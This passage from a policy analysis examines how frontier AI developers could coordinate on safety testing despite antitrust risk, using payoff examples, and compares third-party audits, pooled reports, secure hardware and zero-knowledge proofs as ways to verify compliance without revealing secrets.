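Antitrust fears seem exaggerated for most safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected a special exemption in November, although many wanted guidance. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination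 Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can do more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

The present administration may also be unlikely to prosecute. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail* reports that Woodward has strongly opposed criminal cases against corporations. But private plaintiffs normally have four years to sue, and neither official guidance nor a business review letter stops them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown. They could have emphasised joint safety procedures and presented delayed releases as a consequence.

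Even a lawsuit that the companies expect to win can affect their choices. Suppose joint testing would cost each developer an average of 0.5 points in legal bills and possible damages. The value of joint testing in the original game would fall from 4 to 3.5, and the belief cutoff would rise from 67 to 80 per cent. If the expected cost were more than 1 point, each developer would do better to rush even if it were certain that its rival would test. The cost is probably small for a joint test of cyber safeguards, but it could be large enough to change developers' choices about an explicit agreement to slow training.

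Rushing may also expose developers to lawsuits. On 12 November four non-profit organisations asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If such suits took 0.5 points from a developer whenever it rushed, and joint testing carried no legal penalty, the cutoff would fall to 50 per cent.

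### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Developers also have commercial reasons to say little. A trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing it ends the protection, so California's SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from their safety documents, although they must normally explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Test questions can also be worth protecting because a rival that has them can train its model to pass.

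A trusted third party could inspect a developer and tell rivals only whether it had passed. Rivals may not need much more, since a clean verdict alone gave them confidence in the earlier audit example. To avoid revealing how strong a model is, the third party could give the same "pass" to a model too weak to be dangerous and to a strong model with adequate safeguards. It could also publish all verdicts on fixed dates, so that their timing would not reveal an upcoming release.

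Everyone would have to trust the third party's judgement and discretion. The third party may not be able to keep everything confidential, however. According to AI Central, the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR as well as from AI companies in an investigation of their disclosure and containment practices. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the evaluators would have to report imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Rival developers would still need the evaluators to make their verdict public.

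Pooled reports reveal less than reports that name each developer. Suppose an organisation announces only how many of four developers passed a safety check. If all four passed, naming them would add nothing. If only three passed, the report would also cast suspicion on those three. California's anonymised incident summaries can have the same effect on blameless companies. Anonymity would stop a cartel from punishing a member that cheated, but it would also stop honest developers from responding to the company that failed.

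With so few companies, anonymity is also hard to maintain. Until 2023, US agencies had a safe harbour for health-care surveys, and companies in other industries often used its terms as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and no company could contribute more than a quarter of the total. At least five companies had to take part, so four AI developers could not have qualified. The Danish concrete prices were about three months old too, so delay may not be enough to prevent collusion when the figures name each company. Cryptography can at least hide individual figures from whoever adds them up. Boston employers have used such a method to calculate pay gaps without revealing their payrolls.

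Secure hardware could run a test inside a protected part of a chip that hides both the model and the questions. The chip then signs a statement identifying the program, the model and the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran an early trial of this with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Newer chips can protect much larger models, but rivals would have to trust the chip's maker and whoever controls the server. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer or its cloud provider would have.

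A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a person who cannot tell red from green has one ball of each colour. She puts them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again to a friend who can see the colours. He tells her whether she swapped them. If he were guessing, he would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. She therefore learns that the balls differ in colour, but not which is red. A developer could similarly publish a digital fingerprint of its model and prove that the model it identifies had passed a test, without revealing the model.

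These proofs require a lot of computation. In 2024 the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take more than ten days. Proofs would take longer for frontier models, which are much larger, and for tests in which a model works for hours.

| Method | What rivals learn | What they must trust | Use at frontier scale today |
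|---|---|---|---|
| Third party reports pass or fail | Whether each company passed | The tester's skill, independence and discretion | Feasible, but companies need a common pass mark |
| Pooled, anonymous reports | How many companies passed | The underlying reports, and usually whoever pools them | Easy to run, but anonymity is weak in a small group |
| Secure hardware | The result of a particular test on a particular model | The chip maker and the physical security of the server | Feasible for some tests, but vulnerable to tampering |
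| Zero-knowledge proof | That a model with a known fingerprint passed | The cryptography, and that the company uses that model | Probably too slow for full safety tests |

A valid proof about one model would not show whether the developer was training another. To check a promise to slow down, rivals would also need an account of the developer's computing power, including any undeclared chips. If the companies agreed not to release any model until everyone had passed, a court could still treat that as an agreement on release dates, however little the proofs revealed.
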